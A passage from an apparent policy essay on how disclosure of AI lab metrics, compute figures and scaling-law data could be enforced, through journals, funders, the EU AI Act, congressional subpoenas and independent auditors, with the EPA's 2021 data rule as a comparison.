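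Anthropic has proposed publishing summary measures, rather than raw data, of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. These measures reveal little sensitive information and are easy to track over time, but they need an outside check. The compute check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have covered part of the compute allocation.

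### Who could enforce a rule

Conferences and journals could require the run table and analysis code immediately, because they can refuse to publish papers that lack them. Funders could require the same of the research they fund. None of them can enforce this requirement on a company that posts its results on its own website.

Governments can require companies to disclose information directly. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of many general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the documentation to regulators on request. In the United States, Congress can subpoena documents, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Congress could obtain the unredacted METR report this way without publishing it, but a subpoena covers only a single investigation. Routine checks would need a law that gives an auditor lasting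 access and takes away the company's final say over redactions.

The people who use forecasts could also set conditions. A government agency could announce that it will give little weight to a scaling law without a run table, which would create pressure to release the table with preprints and company reports as well as conference papers. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar in January 2021, with a rule that gave more weight to studies whose underlying data outsiders could check. Scientists objected that the agency would discount good health research based on confidential patient records, and a court struck the rule down within a month on procedural grounds.

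A strict version for AI forecasts would have the same flaw, because it would discount METR's assessment, some of the best-informed evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating. An agency could avoid this by accepting either public data or a report from an auditor who had refitted the private data and was free to publish the result.
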